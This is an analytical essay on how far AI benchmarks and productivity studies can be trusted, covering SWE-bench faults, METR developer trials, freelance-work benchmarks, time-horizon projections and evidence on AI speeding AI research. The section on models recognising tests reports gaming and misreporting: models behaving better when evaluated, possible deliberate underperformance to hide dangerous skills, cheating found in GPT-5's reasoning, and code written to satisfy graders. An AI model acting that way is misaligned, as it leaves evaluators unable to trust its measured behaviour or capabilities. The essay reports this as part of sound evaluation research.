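OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to make a tool read Python's type hints. Its tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the task description doesn't include that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

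Other tests check for things the issue never mentions. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs with a single patch. The task describes only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three.

The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models were already within three points of that. OpenAI's audit is better evidence than Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, because it covered more than the 40 tasks they inspected.

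OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made the same switch on its public dashboard, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of the test.

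A model can score 80.3% only by passing some of the broken tasks, because the rest make up only about 70% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and found other faults in about 25%. Even a model that passed every task with weak tests would need to pass some with other faults to reach 80.3%. It must have inferred requirements that the instructions left out or remembered them from training. A score that high is therefore hard to interpret, and neither benchmark is now a good way to rank leading models.

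### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A test with no faults may still cover only a small part of a job. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, that nearly half come from Django, and that an experienced engineer familiar with the code could finish about 90% of them within an hour. The benchmark's developers removed unclear issues because a program can't fairly grade an answer to an ambiguous request. Programmers often have to work out what an unclear request means, and the benchmark hardly tests this.

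Automatic tests also leave out much of what maintainers look for in a patch. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite on this point, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge. Four of those 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Four patches is a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

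A larger review gave less extreme results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects judged 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they would have accepted only 68% of the human ones.

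This human baseline shows how much maintainers disagree about good code. On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, but maintainers would have merged their patches on only about 21%. So about 37% of the patches that passed the tests were acceptable to maintainers. Dividing that by the human rate of 68%, to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers, gives about 55%. Even with this adjustment, nearly half of the successes on the benchmark would not have been accepted into the project.

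Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR points out that the models had one attempt, but human developers can usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The result is a good estimate of how often somebody could use a first draft unchanged, but not of what an agent could achieve with feedback. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 55% may be out of date, but the difference between the two standards remains.

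### Models that recognise a test

In its reasoning about the "edit_only" task, GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior," though nobody had shown it the tests. It had apparently recognised the kind of exercise it was doing, and a model that does so can write code to satisfy a grader instead of a user.

Models' ability to detect tests is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of capability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. A model that never deletes a user's files during a test might still do so in real work. Capability scores could be too high or too low, because a model might also do badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

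Researchers can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that read GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating. This check works only if the model writes down its real reasons. METR is also considering highly realistic simulations, but isn't sure they are feasible. Records of what a model does in ordinary use avoid much of the problem, because there is no test to recognise.

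### A trial with experienced developers

An imperfect patch can still save time. METR's reviewers estimated that the 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet would take 42 minutes each to bring up to standard, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks. But this estimate is rough and excludes time spent instructing the agent. The tasks came from a randomised trial that measured total time.

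*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

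The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger time savings than the developers had.

The 19% slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The simple difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for that. They also found a slowdown with other methods of analysis. The error in the developers' own estimates is at least as important as the slowdown, because many companies judge AI tools by asking employees how much time the tools save.

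Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, probably because they had little to learn from the AI and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.

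### Why other studies found gains

Bengio and colleagues also cite three studies to support their statement that developers complete "certain tasks" 20–30% faster with AI. One of them, by Paradis and colleagues, found a 21% gain. Becker and colleagues explain that its tasks were written for the experiment, and that such tasks usually require little knowledge of an existing project. In another study of this type, by Peng and colleagues, developers finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server. The model's training data probably included many similar programs.

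These results can all be right, because AI can save a lot of time for somebody who is new to the code and needs a common kind of program, but slow down an expert working on a large project with strict standards.

Other studies measured real work but counted output, such as lines of code or patches, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Counting output can be misleading. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though they finished more slowly. A study that counted only lines would have reported a large gain.

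### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In this trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they are unreliable.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
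| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't prove that AI saved time. But the trial probably missed much of the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

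Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer leaves the four with the larger saving out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back large open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

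*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The raw data give an overall time saving of about 6%, and one correction raises it to about 20%. That correction deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI, so 20% is better read as a plausible high figure than as a best guess.

METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but the trial can't show by how much. Time is also harder to measure now that some developers do other work while an agent runs. The 19% slowdown is good evidence about early 2025 and about how badly people judge their own speed, but it isn't a reasonable estimate for the tools of December 2026.

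### Tests built from paid work

Newer benchmarks use work that people do for a living. For GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025), professionals write tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. The tasks are private at first, which reduces contamination, and the reviewers can notice problems that a program would miss.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Remote Labor Index* that models came close to human professionals on GDPval, a benchmark of specific tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web research. Their own benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, was released the same year and has 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, building designs, video games and data analysis. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of them. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average cost was about $630.

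Most projects came from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished product. An agent gets the instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent succeeds if at least two of them judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

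The 2.5%, scored by an agent called Manus, represents about six fairly cheap projects, worth 1.2% of the total value. Many of the failures were obvious. Across all the agents, about 18% of the submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

These results date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to the agents of December 2026. Newer models were already generally doing better than older ones. Mazeika and colleagues detected this by also having evaluators compare two agents' submissions for the same project and choose the one closer to being acceptable, which can show progress even on projects that both agents fail.

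Judging agents' work will probably get harder as agents improve. The evaluators in 2025 agreed with one another 94% of the time, but two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about as often, because they would both fail nearly everything. The same level of agreement would mean much more if half the projects passed. Evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each submission, which is enough to spot a missing file but may not be enough to find a subtle mistake in a building plan.

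A score on this benchmark also doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do. The benchmark leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes AI look better. It also leaves out back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily judge on their web platform, and this omission may make AI look worse. The human standard may be high as well, since freelancers were unlikely to offer their worst work as samples.

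An agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a project takes a person 11.5 hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole project if the attempt fails. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first wastes about 13 minutes per project on average. At a hypothetical 40%, it would save about four hours. Both estimates assume the person notices every failure. If the person missed one failure in ten at the 40% success rate, about 13% of the accepted projects would be failures.

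### Deciding how far to trust a score

Suppose a small company wants an agent to fix bugs in its billing software and reads that a model scored 80% on a coding benchmark. It could judge the score as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success at the company, and compare that with how the benchmark is scored. If the company needs code that its lead programmer will approve, a score based on automatic tests is probably too high.
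2. Look at a few of the benchmark's tasks. Short, clear bug reports in Python are weak evidence about vague complaints from customers or an old program in another language.
3. Find out whether the answers were public before the model's training ended, and whether anybody has audited the tasks for faults. A lower score on new, private tasks may be better evidence than a higher one on old, public tasks.
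4. Check which tools the model had, how many attempts it could make and how much computing power it used. If the company can't afford the same set-up, it shouldn't expect the same score.
5. Try the agent on about 50 of the company's own recent tasks, including messy ones. The usual reviewer should judge the results, mixed with human work and without knowing which is which. If 30 of the 50 are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%.
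6. Time the whole job with and without AI, including instructions, checking and repairs. Choose at random which tasks get AI, and don't let employees hold back the ones they would hate to do without it.
7. Estimate the cost of a mistake that nobody notices. A success rate that is good enough for a draft report may be far too low for software that charges customers' cards.

The company should repeat the trial when it changes the model or the tools.

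## Projecting capabilities to 2030 and checking the projections

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate, if the length of those tasks kept doubling every seven months. Elsewhere they gave 2027–2028 for the hours-long tasks. They warned that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses. They also cited forecasts by expert panels and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). By December 2026, several of these projections were already out of date.

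### Working out the seven-month projection

The report's starting point is a task length of 30 minutes, roughly GPT-5's 80% time horizon in August 2025. After *m* months, the projected length is

30 minutes × 2^(*m*/7)

The projection for April 2026, eight months later, is 30 × 2.2 = 66 minutes, or 1.1 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released that month and added to METR's results on 8 May, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That is 2.8 times the projected length. Growth from 30 minutes to that length in eight months implies a doubling time of about three months. Even the low end of METR's confidence interval, 1.6 hours, implies a doubling time of under five months, though this ignores the uncertainty in the 30-minute starting figure.

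Growth has been faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Both figures are for the 50% horizon, but the trends at 80% are very similar, so the table applies both doubling times to the same 30-minute starting horizon.

| Doubling time | April 2026 | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2030 |
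|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 hours | 2.4 hours | 8 hours | 283 hours (7 working weeks) |
| 131 days | 1.8 hours | 6.6 hours | 45 hours | 15,000 hours (7.5 working years) |
| 89 days | 3.3 hours | 22 hours | 380 hours | 1.9 million hours (970 working years) |

The 89-day rate comes closest to Mythos Preview's result. METR published the rate in January, before the model came out, so the result is a real test of it. But this is only one model's result, METR gives no confidence interval for the 89 days, and the old task suite gave 109 days for the same period.

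I wouldn't take the last column literally, since nobody could time people on a task that takes 970 years. The column is useful because it shows how sensitive a long projection is to the doubling time. Changing the doubling time from 131 to 89 days multiplies the answer for December 2030 by about 130. Even rounding makes a difference. METR describes its long-run doubling time of 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to six and a half. Using 196 days instead of seven months raises the first row's projection from 283 hours to 491.

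"Several days by 2030" is also a low projection if a day means eight hours of work. The seven-month trend reaches two such days in July 2028 and 95 hours at the start of 2030, which is more than two working weeks. Since 95 hours is about four 24-hour days, the report may be counting days that way, or its wording may be cautious.

### How the starting date and success rate change the answer

If the projection starts from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026 and keeps the seven-month doubling time, the result for December 2030 is 794 hours instead of 283. The difference, which comes from a single strong model, equals about ten months of growth. Some of a record-setting model's lead may be measurement error, so it is safer to start from a line fitted to many models.

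METR's change of task suite also complicates the comparison. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks. If its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, from 25 minutes to about 39, the doubling time between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview was about three and a half months. Without that adjustment, it was a little under three months. Either way, growth was much faster than the report's trend.

The required success rate changes the projected date even more. If one horizon is *r* times as long as another and both double every *T* months, the longer one reaches any given task length *T* × log₂(*r*) months earlier. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes was 4.6 times the report's 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so with a seven-month doubling time, a projection at 50% success reaches a given task length about 15 months before one at 80%.

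A company that needs 99% success has to wait far longer than one that can accept 50%. On the logistic curve in the earlier GPT-5 example, the 50% horizon is about 380 times the 99% horizon, which means a delay of five years if horizons double every seven months. If success instead has a constant half-life, the ratio is 69 and the delay is about three and a half years. Mythos Preview could complete 16-hour tasks about half the time in April 2026, so doubling every seven months would bring 99% success on them between late 2029 and spring 2031. Doubling every 131 days would bring it between mid-2028 and mid-2029. These dates are rough, but they are more relevant to unsupervised work than the headline projection.

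The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes, which was a good reason to expect task length to grow more slowly once models passed that point. Growth accelerated in 2026 instead, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than the same number of doublings would have been in 2024.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the companies' computing budgets. Growth hadn't slowed by late 2026. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth a year, the same rate as in the essay. A seven-month doubling time would mean 3.3-fold growth a year.

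Faisal reported a 50% horizon of one working week (40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra, but there is no published 80% horizon for the model. In METR's data for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026, the 50% horizon was between 4 and 10 times the 80% horizon. If that range still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly 4 to 9 hours. The projection of "several hours by 2027" has therefore probably come true early, at least for well-specified software tasks.

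It is less clear how much of this faster growth extends to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not focused reinforcement learning on such set-ups, but it also had too little early data to detect a change reliably.

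### What the forecasters expected

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The forecasts were for problems that the report calls undergraduate-level. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, which has research-level problems. Scores on different tiers aren't directly comparable, but a model that solves nearly all the research-level problems would very likely pass 75% on the easier ones, so AI has almost certainly reached the 2030 mark more than three years early.

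The same panel also underestimated the pace of progress on famous mathematics problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. It happened in 2026. That alone doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but anyone who thought 2026 was at all likely would have given much more than 60% for 2040. Murphy and colleagues remarked that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In mathematics, the leaders' general expectation of fast progress has held up better so far.

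The institute asked about time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Superforecasters are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Mythos Preview's result came out three days before the survey closed and was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

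The second row is odder than the first because the experts expected growth far slower than the trend since 2019, not just slower than the recent pace. If AI kept to that trend, doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts' median of 2030 implies a doubling time of at least a year and a half.

Forecasters who followed the data closely did better, but their forecasts were still a little low. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. Cotra also gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours, which is roughly the reported horizon of a working week.

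Forecasts of general ability are harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms about nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expected it by 2050. That date looks late given the panel's record in mathematics. But the definition covers every such occupation, so a single weak area would delay AGI, and progress on FrontierMath is limited evidence about the weakest areas.

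### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these projections would be too slow if AI substantially sped up its own development. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, with as much progress in two years as in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. With groups that small, one or two different participants could have moved either median noticeably.

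Much better evidence arrived in November 2026, though the public can see only part of it. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

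The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

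METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and make the doubling partly an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. Newsroom America blurred this distinction by describing the study as claiming that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. The summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that the estimate concerns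 well-specified tasks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary study. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the hidden evidence isn't necessarily stronger than the published part.

Anthropic made a more modest claim publicly in August, reporting that AI had sped up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just under two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible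 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate measures who directs the work rather than how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else sped up, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would also require faster work on the projects people lead, which is plausible given how much code Claude writes for those projects. The ratings may be biased towards Claude, since a Claude model produced them.

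A small experiment suggests that better models speed up the people who use them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compares two models, it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. It also covers only one task with an easily measured result, whereas much of a real project may be spent choosing which experiment to run.

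Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article by Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

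But according to The News International, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. Both statements could be accurate if the gains came after October or if Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely. Anthropic may also have got further than Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't compare the two directly because they use different indexes.

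Whether AI is ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, depends on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a twofold speed-up puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes with 80% success in the scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. Both can be right, because a company can improve its benchmark scores twice as fast while its agents still fail at long, messy assignments.

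Even a genuine doubling doesn't mean that acceleration will feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. Better models provide more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first stage. On the second, a doubling without a computing shortage rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later. The third stage is hard to separate from the first, since anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress must conclude that ordinary research effort yielded more than expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which sceptics would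 most want to read.

### Which OECD scenario fits 2026

The OECD's scenarios describe AI in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues considered all four plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with substantial human help and unreliable results | Passenger aircraft speed after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer but is poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
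| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long digital tasks under high-level direction | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, like a remote employee | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Progress in 2026 best fits the "progress continues" scenario. In the stall scenario, AI hits fundamental limits after 2025, which clearly did not happen in mathematics or software. In the slowdown scenario, gains are slower than in recent years. A month of work is about 160 hours, so a 40-hour time horizon would have to double twice to reach it. That would happen within about seven months at the recent pace, or within 14 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, but only for software tasks with checkable results and at a 50% success rate.

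The pace in those fields resembles the "progress accelerates" scenario, but the range of abilities does not. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. This is nearly a direct test of the scenario's "remote worker", although it covers only one research organisation. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary of the evaluation, and METR approved the final text.

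A strong result on Hong's kind of test, or a doubling of progress at several companies measured the same way, would be a good reason to move to the fourth scenario. One fast year isn't enough to show how capable AI will be in 2030, since aircraft got faster for three decades before their speeds levelled off.

### The UN panel's assessment

The United Nations now has its own scientific assessment, the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, launched on 1 July 2026. The report covers AI's capabilities, likely course and effects on the economy, security and human rights. Its central warning is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". A longer time horizon can support the claim that capabilities are growing, but the warning also needs evidence about how quickly safeguards are improving.

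The panel also warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The software projection is a fair example, since METR's result for Mythos Preview overtook it three months after the Safety Report came out. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be, because Bengio was involved in both. He and the journalist Maria Ressa published a message when the UN report came out.
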